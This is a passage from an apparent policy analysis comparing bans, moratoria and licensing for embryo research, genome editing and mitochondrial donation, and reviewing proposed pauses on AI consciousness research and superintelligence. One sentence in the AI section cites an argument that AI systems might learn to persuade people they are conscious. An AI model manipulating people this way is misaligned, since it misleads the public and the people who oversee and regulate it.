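| No limit in law; the HFEA decides each case | Whatever the HFEA approves | Most summit participants wanted a fixed limit |

The Nuffield Council on Bioethics (2026) recommended extending the limit to 30 days. It concluded that this was ethically justified because the research could improve IVF, reduce miscarriages and help explain developmental conditions.

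The extra two days beyond the HFEA's proposal are for studying the neural tube. In the fourth week, a plate of cells along the embryo's back folds until its edges meet, forming a hollow tube that becomes the brain and spinal cord. If part of the tube stays open, it can cause a serious condition such as spina bifida. The tube normally finishes closing at around 28 days, so a 28-day limit could force researchers to stop just before they saw it close. According to 许, Devaney said that 30 days would give researchers a better chance of seeing the final stages. Robin Lovell-Badge, a stem cell biologist at the Francis Crick Institute in London, added that many congenital diseases originate in this period, when other organs are also starting to form.

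Thirty days would be the maximum, and anyone who wanted to go past day 14 would have to justify a specific limit for their project. The HFEA would approve that limit, then monitor and enforce it as a condition of the licence. A team studying gastrulation might get 18 days, for example, while one studying neural tube closure might get 29.

This is a sensible form of refinement, because the HFEA could approve short extensions first and longer ones only after researchers had shown that embryos were developing normally. This would bring most of the benefits of moving the limit by two or three days at a time, without a new law for every step. It would also shift much of the judgement from Parliament to a licence committee, so the public would need to see the committee's reasons as well as the 30-day limit.

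### Would the limit keep moving?

The Center for Bioethics and Culture's *Pushing the limits on embryo research* (2021) warns that if 14 days gives way to 28, then to six weeks and eight weeks, "there will be no bottom". Someone could accept research at day 30 and still make this slippery-slope argument, because they fear that after one extension nobody would be able to prevent later ones.

Supporters of a change can reply that the limit was always meant as a place to stop and think. The Nuffield Council's ethics briefing describes this view, in which the rule is a regulatory "fence" where people pause, assess new developments and decide deliberately whether to continue. On this view, Parliament's willingness to reconsider the limit would be a sign that the system works.

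Anna Smajdor, a philosopher at the University of Oslo, said in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to report from an independent ethics body* that the rule had little or no effect when Parliament adopted it, because nobody could keep an embryo alive for 14 days. Scientists began calling for an extension when that changed. She wondered whether the rule had ever been a moral constraint, or just a symbol of what the public would accept.

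The 14-day rule has lasted 36 years, but for the first 26 scientists could not culture human embryos long enough to break it. Its survival is therefore weak evidence that a new limit would hold. A 30-day limit would also start out of reach, more than two weeks beyond the longest published human embryo cultures. It would be properly tested only when researchers could reach it and had good reasons to continue.

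Only some arguments for extending the limit indicate where the new limit should be. Greely's does, because it gets weaker once researchers can obtain donated tissue. But the HFEA also argued that it was ethical to "extract the maximum research value out of every precious embryo", which would support 56 days just as well as 28, and scientists have already identified useful experiments for that later period.

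Sentience is a firmer barrier. Summit participants treated it as a red line, and even Lovell-Badge, who welcomes the 30-day limit, thinks 56 days is not far from it. The critics are probably right that someone will ask for another extension, but they exaggerate when they say the extensions would never stop. The proposal is weakest between day 30 and the earliest plausible sentience, where a lack of public support may be the main obstacle to a further extension.

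### Usefulness and moral status

Ben Hurlbut, who complained in 2019 about the lack of public deliberation on genome editing, accepts that experiments past day 14 would probably produce many discoveries, but argues that this doesn't justify removing an ethical boundary. According to 许, Hurlbut compares these experiments to destroying groups of neurons in a living person's brain. Scientists would certainly learn something valuable, but society forbids it even if the person consents.

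The comparison shows that usefulness alone does not justify an experiment. It does not show that 14 days is the right limit, because the person in the example has full moral status and people disagree about whether an embryo does. Those who think an embryo has full status from conception should also object to experiments on day 5. On a gradualist view, moral status grows as the embryo develops, so research on day 30 needs a stronger justification than research on day 13 but is not necessarily wrong.

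Religious views vary too. One prominent Christian position is that life deserves protection from conception. Some Jewish and Islamic thinkers consider day 40 important because they believe an embryo may first receive a soul then, though the Nuffield Council cautions that this does not mean they approve of all research before that day.

However, extending the limit would give up one of Warnock's two reasons for it. By day 30 an embryo can no longer become two individuals, so individuation cannot justify the new boundary. Supporters would have to rely mainly on the absence of sentience, along with the expected benefits. They may be right to do so, but it would change the moral argument for the limit as well as its length. When the review began, Danielle Hamm, director of the Nuffield Council on Bioethics, said that the fundamental ethical considerations might be largely unchanged since 1990,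 but that scientific progress and changing social norms could affect how people weigh them.

### Is it too soon?

Some people who accept embryo research think scientists should do more research within the 14-day limit before it is extended. Studies of days 7 to 14 became possible only recently. If an embryo in a dish does not develop as it would in the womb, observing it for longer may produce misleading results.

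The HFEA replied that researchers need not answer every question about the first two weeks first, because studying later embryos would answer different questions. This is correct, since studying embryos at day 10 can't show how the neural tube closes. But the reply doesn't address the concern about abnormal development. Researchers could address part of that concern before going further by improving their cultures and comparing cultured embryos near day 14 with preserved ones of the same age. A licence committee could reasonably require such evidence before approving a much longer experiment.

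Embryos for research are also scarce. UK patients donated around 17,000 in 2004 but only 675 in 2019. The Nuffield Council heard that one intensive laboratory might use about 300 a year, so the 2019 total would have supplied about two such laboratories. Projects past day 14 could therefore compete for embryos with unfinished work on earlier stages.

Better recruitment, which summit participants wanted, might help. In a 2017 HFEA survey of 188 IVF patients, 58% preferred donating embryos to research over having them discarded. But only 12 UK clinics, about a tenth of the total, actively recruit research donors.

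### How much public support is there?

Survey results depend heavily on who answered and what they were asked. When YouGov asked 1,740 people in the UK in 2017 about extending the limit to 28 days, 48% were in favour, 19% wanted to keep 14 days, 10% wanted to ban embryo research and 23% did not know.

Opponents cite a very different result from a 2023 HFEA consultation on making the 1990 Act easier to amend through secondary legislation, meaning regulations that ministers make under an existing Act. The change could have let ministers alter the 14-day limit without a completely new law. The anti-abortion site LifeNews reports in *UK Scientists Want to Kill Unborn Babies With Beating Hearts* (2026) that 97% of the 4,563 members of the public who answered this question were opposed. Its figures imply that only 91 of the other 782 respondents, who included interest groups, were against the change.

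People who choose to answer a consultation are not a representative sample, and this question was mainly about how to amend the law. Someone could support a 28-day limit but want Parliament to debate it fully. The poll is therefore better evidence of public opinion on the limit itself, though it is nine years old. The consultation shows that many committed opponents would resist giving ministers an easier way to move the limit. Requiring a new Act makes each extension slower but also gives some protection against the slippery slope.

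LifeNews also objects that nobody asked the Citizens' Summit to vote on 30 days. It quotes the Nuffield Council's finding that many participants saw the existing rule as "a strong basis for public acceptance of the science". The objection is a fair criticism of any claim that the summit endorsed 30 days, because the working group chose that number. The dialogue does support a fixed limit and careful oversight.

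Smajdor also objects to the information people received. Scientists, who stand to gain most directly from the change, described the possible benefits. She points out that promises of cures from embryonic stem cells now look exaggerated, and calls the benefits of longer cultures "profoundly speculative". Norah Fogarty, an embryo researcher at King's College London, replied that the public wants research into miscarriage and congenital conditions, and that scientists must study the stages at which these problems arise. She also defended the size of the summit as normal for this kind of exercise.

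The summit heard from people outside science, which partly answers Smajdor. But scientists were probably the only people who could explain what longer cultures might achieve, and some of them had a stake in the answer. Fogarty and Lovell-Badge, who both support the extension, had reviewed an earlier version of the council's science briefing. This is an ordinary way to check facts and doesn't suggest that the briefing is wrong. Still, it would have been useful for sceptical scientists to estimate how likely the promised treatments are and how soon they might arrive.

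### Embryo models and the problem of counting days

Scientists can now grow stem-cell-based embryo models, which are structures that resemble parts of an early embryo but are made without an egg or sperm. One kind, the gastruloid, closely resembles some parts of an embryo at 18 to 21 days. Gastruloids generally lack the region where the brain develops, although researchers have recently found ways to add a brain-like part. Other models are more complete and reproduce development from just after implantation to the start of organ formation.

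Days cannot be counted from fertilisation in an embryo model, because the model is made from stem cells without fertilisation. Researchers could count from the start of the experiment, but the stem cells already resemble cells from an embryo several days old, so a model may reach a given stage in fewer days than an embryo would. The primitive streak is not a reliable marker either, because a model could develop some later features without forming a normal streak.

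*How to Rethink the Fourteen-Day Rule* warned that such structures could raise moral concerns but fall outside most embryo research policies. In the UK, the 1990 Act does not explicitly regulate them, and Thompson calls its definition of an embryo vague and arguably inadequate. A scientist may therefore have to destroy an embryo on day 14 but remain free to study a model that resembles part of a 21-day-old embryo.

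Whether this is inconsistent depends on why embryos deserve protection. If the reason is their potential to become a person, an embryo model that could never develop into a baby doesn't have it. If the reason is sentience, a model with working brain tissue could eventually deserve more protection than a 14-day embryo, which has no brain. A limit for models should probably depend on features such as the capacity to feel pain, even though inspectors would find these much harder to check than a date.

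UK researchers have had a voluntary code of practice for embryo models since 2024. The Nuffield Council wants Parliament to go further by clarifying that models and embryos are legally distinct, banning anyone from placing a model in a human or animal womb to start a pregnancy, and creating a "regulatory sandbox" in which officials could test flexible forms of oversight. It opposes treating models as embryos because a similar legal interpretation has effectively halted this research in Australia.

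Scientists need real embryos to check whether embryo models are accurate, so the models do not make longer embryo research unnecessary. The 14-day rule prevents scientists from comparing the models with living embryos after day 14. A limited extension could reduce the number of embryos they need in the long run. If models matched a small number of real embryos at day 20 or 25, researchers could use the models for many later experiments. On Greely's reasoning, Parliament would then have grounds to lower the limit again.

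## Compared with permanent bans and licensing

In December 2026, the Nuffield Council on Bioethics proposed a 30-day limit for embryo research that combines a fixed legal boundary with separate approval for each project. Governments more often choose one main instrument. They can ban an activity permanently, suspend it with a moratorium, or license it by having a standing authority approve or refuse each project under set rules. A permanent ban has no scheduled end, though a parliament can repeal it.

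| | Permanent ban | Graded moratorium | Licensing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has to prove their case? | Anyone who wants to change the law | Depends on the default at expiry and the exit conditions | Usually the applicant, for one project at a time |
| What happens if nobody acts? | The activity stays illegal | The moratorium lapses or continues, depending on the default | New projects usually wait; approved ones continue |
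| How fast can the rule change? | Slowly, through a new law or treaty | On a set date, though often only to renew it | Quickly for one project, slowly for a new kind of activity |
| How much evidence does it produce? | Little, except from permitted research and other countries | Depends on the research exemption | The most, including results from actual use |
| How well do people comply? | Better under criminal law than guidelines, but people can go abroad | Well in a small field that agrees with it | Well among licence holders, who have a legal route |
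| What do errors cost? | Lost benefits that are hard to see | Delay, or a premature end | Harm to the first people affected |

### National bans on heritable genome editing

Germany's Embryo Protection Act of 1990 punishes anyone who artificially alters the DNA of human germline cells with up to five years in prison. The ban has no expiry date. When the government introduced the bill, it argued that developing such changes would require experiments on people, and that the failures would do irreversible harm. Lawmakers can therefore adopt a permanent ban for reasons that later evidence might weaken, without requiring anyone to review that evidence.

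The Council of Europe's Oviedo Convention, a 1997 treaty on human rights in medicine, covers more countries, though Germany and Britain have never signed it. Article 13 allows changes to the human genome only to prevent, diagnose or treat disease, and only if the aim is not to change the genome of any descendants. According to Genetic Literacy Project's *Drawing a line* (2022), the ban binds the 29 countries that have ratified the treaty, and a detailed re-examination concluded that it was not out of date. So a ban can be reviewed even if it has no expiry date.

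*Human Germline and Heritable Genome Editing* (Baylis, Darnovsky and colleagues, 2020) is the most thorough count of national rules. It surveyed 106 countries and found relevant policies in 96. According to Dalhousie University (2020), 70 countries prohibited heritable editing outright and five prohibited it with possible exceptions. The others had no clear position or did not mention it, and none explicitly permitted it.

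Rules on editing embryos in the laboratory, without starting a pregnancy, were much looser. Only 23 countries prohibited it, 11 explicitly permitted it and 56 had no policy. Many countries therefore ban the birth of an edited child but not the research that might make editing safe, which is close to what Lander and colleagues wanted from a moratorium.

The survey counts countries by the text of their policies and doesn't measure how well those policies work. In a reply to a critic, Darnovsky and colleagues (2021) explained that they had not examined each policy in its national context or predicted how courts might change it. Guidelines, such as those in place when He Jiankui did his experiment, are harder to enforce than legislation. *Legal reflections on the case of genome-edited babies* cites an earlier survey of 39 countries, in which 25 had bans based on legislation and four, including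 China and Japan, had only guidelines.

Both countries have since passed laws. China added a ban on implanting edited or cloned embryos to Article 336 of its criminal code, according to BioEdge's *New Chinese law bans alteration of human genome*. Japan's guidelines prohibited implanting edited embryos but carried no penalties, according to Kyodo News' *Japan eyes legal ban, penalties on implanting gene-edited human embryos* (2025). On 17 July 2026 its parliament made implantation a crime, punishable by up to ten years in prison, a fine of up to ten million yen, or both. Jiji Press' *Japan Enacts Bill to Regulate Gene-Edited "Designer Babies"* adds that the law also covers embryos made from eggs and sperm grown from stem cells. This closes a loophole, since someone could otherwise edit the stem cells instead of the embryo.

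South Africa briefly seemed to permit heritable editing, until its ethics council withdrew the section on it from the national research guidelines. Baylis and Hasson (2024) argued in *South Africa amended its research guidelines* that new wording appeared to make the country the first to explicitly permit the creation of edited children. The chair of the ethics council replied that the guidelines legalised nothing, because the National Health Act prohibits the practice and sets a penalty of up to five years in prison. But the words she quoted, in a statement reported by Daily Maverick (2024), forbid "reproductive cloning of a human being", and it is at least debatable whether that covers editing. A ban without an expiry date can become unclear as technology changes, and legislators have no scheduled renewal at which to fix the wording.

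### Licensing mitochondrial donation in Britain

Britain's approach to mitochondrial disease began with a prohibition and ended with licensing. In 2005 a team at Newcastle University received a licence to study pronuclear transfer in the laboratory. In this variant of the treatment that researchers proposed in 1995, doctors fertilise the patient's egg and the donor's egg before replacing the nuclear DNA in the donor's egg with that from the patient's.

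The team reported some success in 2008, and there were calls to let the regulator, the HFEA, license the technique for patients, according to *Relatively (im) material*. Parliament amended the law that year. Treatment stayed illegal, but ministers could now permit it, for serious mitochondrial disease only, through regulations approved by both Houses. Expert panels convened by the HFEA reviewed the science in 2011, 2013 and 2014. They found no evidence that the techniques were unsafe but asked for more experiments. Parliament approved the regulations in 2015, and after another scientific review the HFEA licensed the Newcastle clinic in 2017. An HFEA committee also has to approve each patient.

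*Mitochondrial Donation and PGT to Reduce Risk of Mitochondrial DNA Disease* (Hyslop, Blakely and colleagues, July 2025) reports the results. It compares pronuclear transfer with preimplantation genetic testing, in which doctors choose the woman's own embryos with the fewest faulty mitochondria.

| | Pronuclear transfer | Embryo testing |
|---|---|---|
| Patients whose eggs doctors injected with sperm | 22 | 39 |
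| Patients with a confirmed pregnancy | 8 (36%) | 16 (41%) |
| Pregnancies per embryo transfer | 20% | 39% |
| Children born | 8, with one pregnancy continuing | 18 |
| Faulty mitochondrial DNA in the children's blood | Undetectable to 16% | Undetectable to 7%, in the 10 children with results |

By then the HFEA had approved pronuclear transfer for 32 women. The two groups are not directly comparable, because doctors generally offered pronuclear transfer to women for whom testing was unlikely to find a suitable embryo.

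The main worry was that some of the mother's mitochondria would move across with the nucleus and then multiply. In laboratory studies, the mother's mitochondrial DNA completely replaced the donor's in about a fifth of stem cell lines from such embryos. In a trial of a related technique for infertility, the mother's DNA made up 40% to 60% of the mitochondrial DNA in one of six babies. The highest level among the Newcastle children was 16%. For comparison, the clinic prefers not to transfer tested embryos with more than 30% faulty mitochondrial DNA. These results are encouraging, but levels in blood may not match those in other organs, and data on eight young children cannot rule out rare or late problems.

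No laboratory experiment could have shown how much of the mother's mitochondrial DNA a child would carry. This is dependent learning, and licensing allowed it on a scale small enough that a failure would have affected only a few families. But the process was slow. Eight years passed between the first research licence and the second major review, and another twelve before the clinical results. *Current state of the art in the transmission of mitochondrial DNA*, a 2026 review, found that only Britain and Australia had legally regulated pronuclear transfer.

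### Burdens, defaults and speed

Under a permanent ban, people who want to do the research have to persuade legislators, who can ignore their evidence. A licence applicant only has to show that one project meets the existing rules. Under a moratorium, who bears the burden of proof depends on whether the ban expires or continues by default. Clinton's draft cloning law put the burden on people who wanted to continue the ban, while the whaling moratorium puts it on people who want to resume hunting.

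Licensing schemes can also reverse the burden. The HFEA must approve each patient's mitochondrial treatment before it starts, so the treatment can't go ahead if the committee doesn't act. Japan's new law has a lighter scheme for basic research on edited embryos. Scientists submit a plan and wait 60 days, then can begin unless the government orders them to change or stop the work. This protects researchers from paralysis like that which followed the closure of the US Ethics Advisory Board. The same rule would be reckless for an experiment that could start a pandemic, because one overworked official could let it through by failing to act.

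A popular ban can pass quickly. Japan's law took seven months from the expert panel's agreement to final passage. Relaxing a ban usually takes much longer, and Britain needed seven years even after ministers had the power to do it. But once Parliament had approved mitochondrial donation in principle, the HFEA could decide on each patient without another vote. A moratorium with an expiry date at least puts the question back on the agenda, though legislators may postpone the decision again, as they did in Switzerland and Israel.

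### What the US stem cell limit did to research

The best measurements of how much a restriction sets back research come from President Bush's August 2001 rule, which limited federal money for human embryonic stem cell research to existing cell lines. The rule left private and state-funded work legal and lasted until March 2009.

Furman, Murray and Stern (2012), in *Growing Stem Cells*, estimated the policy's effect by counting how often American and foreign scientists cited 16 important early papers on human embryonic stem cells each year. For comparison, they did the same with 51 papers on RNA interference, a way of switching off genes that became a major field at about the same time and faced no such restriction. If the American share of follow-up work fell for stem cells but not for RNA interference, the policy would be a likely cause.

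Based on this comparison, American follow-up research was about 51% lower than expected in 2001, 59% lower in 2002 and 2003, and 29% lower from 2004 to 2007. By 2007 the gap was no longer statistically significant.

The best-funded scientists recovered first. Research at the top 25 American universities fell by about 33% on average and recovered almost completely after 2003, while research at other institutions fell by 46%. In 2004 Harvard founded a stem cell institute, which had received about $50 million from donors by 2006. It kept this research physically separate from federally funded work. Papers with foreign co-authors recovered after 2001. State governments also promised money, but little of it had reached laboratories when the recovery began.

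Vakili, McGahan and colleagues (2015), in *Progress in Human Embryonic Stem Cell Research in the United States*, concluded instead that the policy had no significant effect on the total amount of American research. They counted 1,847 papers on human embryonic stem cells from 1999 to 2010. Scientists in the United States contributed to 34% of them, the same as their share of papers on RNA interference and slightly more than their share of other stem cell research. Löser, Kobold and colleagues (2012), in *Scope and Impact of International Research in Human Pluripotent Stem Cells*, also found no drop in the American contribution.

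These findings conflict less than they seem to. Vakili and colleagues found only 42 papers from the field's first five years, so even a severe early decline would barely change the total for the whole period. They also report that American research lagged at first. The loss was most likely sharp but temporary.

It is less certain how large the loss was and how much of it the rule caused. Much of the research published in 2001 must have started before August, since Furman and colleagues allow six months to a year between starting a project and publishing it. They attribute the 2001 decline to uncertainty after the 2000 presidential election. If they are right, scientists may avoid a field merely because they don't know what the rules will be. That is a drawback of moratoria that come up for renewal every few years, and a stable licensing system mostly avoids it.

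The lasting damage was probably to the research the policy targeted. Moon and Cho (2014), in *Differential Impact of Science Policy on Subfields*, found that the United States did well in the field overall but almost lost its ability to compete in deriving new cell lines. Such work made up less than a tenth of the papers, so the decline doesn't show in the totals. Some scientists also blame the policy for the continued use of a few old lines around the world, though *Power-Laws and the Use of Pluripotent Stem Cell Lines* calls the scientific basis for this claim obscure. None of these studies measured whether any treatments were delayed.

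### Where restricted work goes

The American scientists complied with the funding limit, but much of the research moved to other funders and places. Vakili and colleagues found it increasingly concentrated in states that paid for it, especially California and Massachusetts. Almost 30% of American papers had foreign co-authors. American stem cell scientists worked with colleagues in permissive countries 3.9 times as often as with those in restrictive ones, compared with 1.5 times in the comparison fields. Interviewees in China, India and Brazil told another researcher that American reluctance had given their countries an opportunity.

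Stricter national rules were more strongly associated with lower output. From 1999 to 2010, ten restrictive countries, including Germany, Japan and France, produced 11% of papers on human embryonic stem cells but 28% of other stem cell papers. Germany alone produced 4% of the embryonic stem cell papers and 8% of the others. Thirty-four permissive countries produced 54% of the embryonic stem cell papers and 43% of the others. Some of this gap may reflect public attitudes that would have discouraged the research anyway, but it suggests that laws restrain scientists more than the loss of one funder does.

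Whether a restriction still works when research moves abroad depends on its purpose. If Germans want their own laboratories not to destroy embryos, a ban achieves that even if laboratories in Israel do the work. But a restriction meant to prevent a pandemic achieves nothing if the experiment moves to another country, where weaker supervision may make it more dangerous.

Patients as well as researchers can go abroad to avoid a ban. In 2016 a child was born after a team from New York used a form of mitochondrial donation and transferred the embryo in Mexico, where no specific rule stopped them. In November 2026 the news site STAT described companies selling such treatments to patients who travel. Licensing can reduce such travel by giving people a legal option at home, where doctors can follow the children's health. But Britain's scheme covers only serious mitochondrial disease, so people who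 want the technique for infertility still have a reason to go abroad.

Criminal law at least applies to a doctor who stays in the country. The three known children with edited genomes were all born in China before it changed its criminal code to outlaw the practice. This is weak evidence that the threat of prison deters people, because very few anywhere have tried to create such children.

### What mistakes cost

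In the small model used earlier, with a 20% chance of harm, a possible gain of 20 and a possible loss of 100, a permanent ban is worth 0. A licensed trial at a tenth of full scale is worth about 12.4 if it is certain to settle the question and officials act on the result.

Suppose the regulator has been captured, meaning that it serves the people it regulates, and it approves full-scale research in half the cases where the trial shows harm. The value of licensing then falls to 4.4. This is still higher than the value of a ban, and it remains so unless the regulator approves more than about 77% of such cases. Even a fairly bad licensing authority can therefore be better than a ban when harms are moderate and grow with the scale of the work.

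If the possible loss is 1,000, however, the trial is worth −5.6 even with an honest regulator, because the trial itself risks too much, so a ban is better than licensing. A moratorium is better still if safer studies can settle the question and its judges almost never approve harmful research. On these numbers, licensing suits research like mitochondrial donation, where a failure harms few people, but it is a poor way to find out whether mirror bacteria are dangerous.

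The harms of licensing are also easier to notice than those of a ban. If a licensed treatment injures a child, people can see who approved it. Couples who never have a healthy child because of a ban are much harder to count. Almost three decades passed between the 1995 proposal for treating mitochondrial disease and the first birth under Britain's scheme. Some of that time was needed for research, and nobody knows how many families the delay affected. Regulators therefore have a reason to be too cautious, which partly offsets the danger of capture.

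### Stating a value, or learning by permission

Supporters can defend a permanent ban without claiming that it produces better evidence. A ban can express the view that making edited children is wrong whatever it achieves, while a moratorium with scientific exit conditions implies that researchers can earn permission by doing enough good experiments. Someone who holds the first view would mislead people by agreeing to such conditions. There is also a practical argument for bans. The Center for Genetics and Society's *Assessing the Global Policy Landscape for Human Germline and Heritable Genome Editing* points to the near-consensus among existing national policies as a possible basis for a global agreement. For the 70 countries that already had an outright ban, adopting a moratorium instead would reopen a question they had settled.

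This is a good reason to keep the bans if their supporters really object on principle. But people may support the same ban for different reasons. The German government, for example, based its argument on failed experiments. Bans also don't always last. Australia's parliament outlawed all cloning of human embryos in 2002 and allowed it for research four years later. A broad ban can also cover cases its drafters never considered. A strict ban on every heritable change would have prevented the births of the eight Newcastle children, though many people who oppose designer babies don't object to those births.

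The best argument for licensing is that officials can tell such cases apart and learn from each one before approving the next. The main worry is regulatory capture. Fees from fertility clinics supply most of the HFEA's income, and it has licensed only one clinic for mitochondrial donation. That clinic's staff treat the patients, helped to develop the technique and wrote up the results, so the regulator depends heavily on one team for its evidence. This doesn't show that anyone acted badly, since few other people have the skills. The 32 approvals don't show that the HFEA is lenient either, unless we know how many applications it refused.

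Britain limited the damage a captured regulator could do by dividing decisions between the HFEA and Parliament. The HFEA chooses which patients qualify, so if captured it could approve the wrong ones, but only Parliament can extend the treatment to infertility or permit the editing of nuclear genes.

A licensing system needs an authority that people already trust and rules for it to apply. By the time the HFEA licensed mitochondrial donation, it had been inspecting fertility clinics for 25 years. The scientists who paused recombinant DNA research in 1974 had no equivalent, and used the pause to help create one. A graded moratorium is most useful when an activity may be acceptable under supervision but nobody yet has the knowledge or authority to supervise it.

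## Moratoria proposed for AI research

Nobody knows how to tell whether a machine is conscious, and no authority licenses attempts to build a conscious one. In *Artificial Suffering*, Metzinger (2021) called for a global ban until 2050 on all research that aims at artificial consciousness or knowingly risks creating it. His proposal is the most explicitly graded of the moratoria proposed for AI, because he planned from the start for people to revise it as they learn more.

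### Metzinger's argument

Metzinger, a German philosopher of mind, argues that nobody should risk increasing suffering in the universe without very good reasons. Conscious machines might suffer, and they might one day far outnumber people. He calls this danger an "explosion of negative phenomenology", meaning a vast increase in experiences that a conscious being would avoid if it could. The increase could be irreversible. Nobody has a good theory of consciousness, or a theory of suffering that would apply to computers as well as brains, so nobody can calculate the risk. Metzinger considers it unethical to take such a large risk without being able to calculate it.

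He pairs the ban with a duty to pay for research on the risk. That research could lead governments to repeal the ban before 2050, keep it in full after 2050, or narrow it gradually as people work out which kinds of conscious experience, if any, they want machines to have.

Metzinger gives no reason for choosing 2050 and doesn't say who would decide whether to repeal or extend the ban. He doubts that political institutions could make that decision. He sat on the European Commission's expert group on AI from 2018 to 2020, and reports that the group removed long-term risks, including artificial suffering, from its documents, mainly because of industry lobbyists. He concludes that scientists must first find a solution themselves. This would leave the decision partly to people whose work the ban stops, as in the flu researchers' pause of 2012.

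The ban's scope is also hard to define. Metzinger (2025), in *Applied ethics*, endorses an argument by the philosophers Jeff Sebo and Robert Long that the chance of some AI systems being conscious by 2030 is much higher than 0.1%. A developer who agrees with them arguably takes this risk knowingly whenever it trains a more advanced model, so the ban could cover much ordinary AI research. But a developer who has never thought about the question could continue the same work. A rule based on how a system works would treat both developers the same way.

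### Four conditions that could narrow the ban

Metzinger lists four things that he thinks any system needs to suffer. If he is right, engineers can prevent a system from suffering by reliably leaving out one of them.

| Condition | What the system must have | How engineers might leave it out |
|---|---|---|
| Conscious experience | Some experience of any kind | Build only unconscious systems |
| A phenomenal self-model | A conscious model of itself, so that it experiences a bad state as its own | Build a conscious system with no sense of self |
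| Negative valence | States that represent something as bad, built into the self-model | Build a system without such states |
| Transparency | No ability to recognise its self-model as only a model, so that it cannot distance itself from a bad state | Let the system recognise that the model is a representation |

Metzinger does not claim that a system meeting all four conditions must suffer. But regulators could use the list to refine a ban, permitting systems that clearly lack one condition and keeping the ban for the rest. Metzinger proposes a red line at the second condition, and says that nobody should intentionally create an artificial self, however rudimentary, while people know so little.

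The fourth condition might be the easiest to remove without losing useful abilities. Metzinger cites a 2020 paper by Aman Agarwal and Shimon Edelman, who thought that a machine could keep the benefits of a self-model while recognising it as a model. But they expected this to need extra computation, which would give companies a reason not to do it. Metzinger also warns that suffering would be commercially attractive if it made machines learn faster.

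All four conditions concern conscious states, which an inspector cannot observe. An inspector can check the embryo rule by counting 14 days, but nobody has found a comparable measure for a machine's sense of self. Until someone does, regulators could apply Metzinger's refinement only by relying on a disputed theory of consciousness.

The research needed to settle these disputes may be dangerous. Metzinger admits that scientists trying to understand artificial suffering might create the first case of it, which he calls a possible "diabolic dialectic". Malicious people could also use a detailed understanding of suffering to cause it more efficiently. Scientists can start by studying human and animal brains, which doesn't risk creating a new kind of sufferer, but that work may never show whether the same processes would produce suffering in a computer.

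### Is the danger too speculative to ban?

Krzanowski (2024), in *Questioning the Moratorium on Synthetic Phenomenology*, argues that Metzinger makes a category error, like that in the sentence "The number two is blue". People know that humans suffer, and have good evidence that some animals do. Conscious machines do not exist, so Krzanowski thinks Metzinger has no grounds for assuming that they would suffer as living things do. He does not object to philosophers speculating about such machines, but he does not think speculation can justify a worldwide ban.

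Krzanowski is wrong that Metzinger said every conscious machine would suffer, which weakens this objection. Metzinger's four conditions imply that some would not, and he repeated in 2025 that not all conscious systems can suffer. His argument requires only a serious possibility that some would. Jonathan Edwards, who reviewed Krzanowski's preprint, agreed that Metzinger mixes up categories but thought the critique too thin to publish because it did not examine in detail which of Metzinger's assumptions might be false.

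Krzanowski also argues that ignorance is a reason to do careful research rather than ban it. He adds that other AI research is just as uncertain and that nobody calls for it to stop, though by 2024 some people were doing so. The first argument is stronger, because a ban on all research that risks creating consciousness could stop some of the work needed to understand it. In a note, he raises the common worry that a ban might push research into secret or military laboratories.

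By 2025 Metzinger thought the most immediate risk was that people would wrongly believe machines are conscious. His commentary does not repeat the call for a moratorium, but it suggests prohibiting language models from calling themselves "I". He also cites an argument that AI systems might learn to persuade people that they are conscious. If they did, neither a machine's statements nor public opinion would be good evidence for changing a ban.

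### When to allow digital minds

*Provisionally Preventive Digital Minds Governance*, a blog essay, discusses what should end a ban on creating digital minds. Its author favours preventing their creation for now, because society would probably mistreat them and even well-meaning people do not know what would be good for them. Both problems may fade with time, so the author prefers a provisional ban to a permanent one. The essay groups the possible conditions for ending the ban into four classes.

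| Class | Examples | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Risk-reduction | A suitably low risk of large-scale digital suffering | Someone has to estimate the risk and decide how low is low enough |
| Technological | Tools that monitor a digital mind's welfare; a safe AI with general human-level abilities | The AI might itself be a digital mind |
| Epistemic | Evidence about which systems are digital minds and what is good for them | Experts may not converge |
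| Societal | Democratic support; institutions that protect digital minds; international agreements | Public support could rest on false beliefs about machines |

The last column is a judgement about the examples and does not come from the essay. A safe general AI is an especially awkward exit condition because, if it would be conscious, nobody could build it without breaking the ban it is supposed to end. Monitoring tools are a better exit condition because researchers can develop them on existing systems, provided those systems are not already conscious.

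The essay suggests stricter conditions for lifting the ban where doing so would be hard to reverse. Lifting it would be only partly reversible, since governments could stop people from creating more digital minds but would still have to protect those that already existed. The conditions also depend on what society plans to do after the ban. A society that plans only to protect digital minds from abuse needs less preparation than one that plans to include them fully in its institutions. The essay does not yet choose among the possible conditions, but recommends a procedure for adjusting them as evidence arrives.

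### Calls to stop advanced AI

Other campaigners want a halt because advanced AI may endanger people. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a US nonprofit, used an open letter to ask all AI laboratories to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. Companies and outside experts would use the time to write shared safety protocols, and governments would impose a moratorium if companies did not stop quickly. More than 30,000 people signed the letter, but no leading company paused. Elon Musk, who signed it, had registered a new AI company, xAI, earlier that month.

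In October 2025 the same institute published a much shorter statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that far outperforms people at essentially all mental tasks. The signatories wanted the prohibition to remain at least until there was both "broad scientific consensus" that development would be safe and controllable and "strong public buy-in".

Some groups have set out terms for governments to sign. In 2024 the campaign group ControlAI proposed preventing superintelligence for 20 years. In November 2025 researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US group that thinks superintelligence would probably kill everyone, published a draft treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China. The treaty would ban training AI models with more than 10²⁴ calculations and require monitoring of training runs that use between 10²² and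 10²⁴. These limits resemble the two size thresholds that Parson and Keith suggested for climate engineering.

*Slowing Down the Race to Superintelligence*, a blog post by a supporter of the superintelligence statement, makes a simpler proposal. The United States and China would agree on how many gigawatts of new data centres each may build.

| Proposal | What stops | Clock | What would end it | Judge |
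|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metzinger, 2021 | Research that aims at or knowingly risks artificial consciousness | Until 2050, subject to revision | Better understanding of consciousness and suffering | Not named |
| Open letter, 2023 | Training systems more powerful than GPT-4 | At least six months | Time, during which experts write safety protocols | Independent experts audit the protocols; nobody decides on restarting |
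| Superintelligence statement, 2025 | Developing superintelligence | None | Scientific consensus on safety, and public support | Not named |
| MIRI draft treaty, 2025 | Large training runs and research towards superintelligence | No fixed end | Development can proceed without catastrophic risk | Bodies set up under the treaty |

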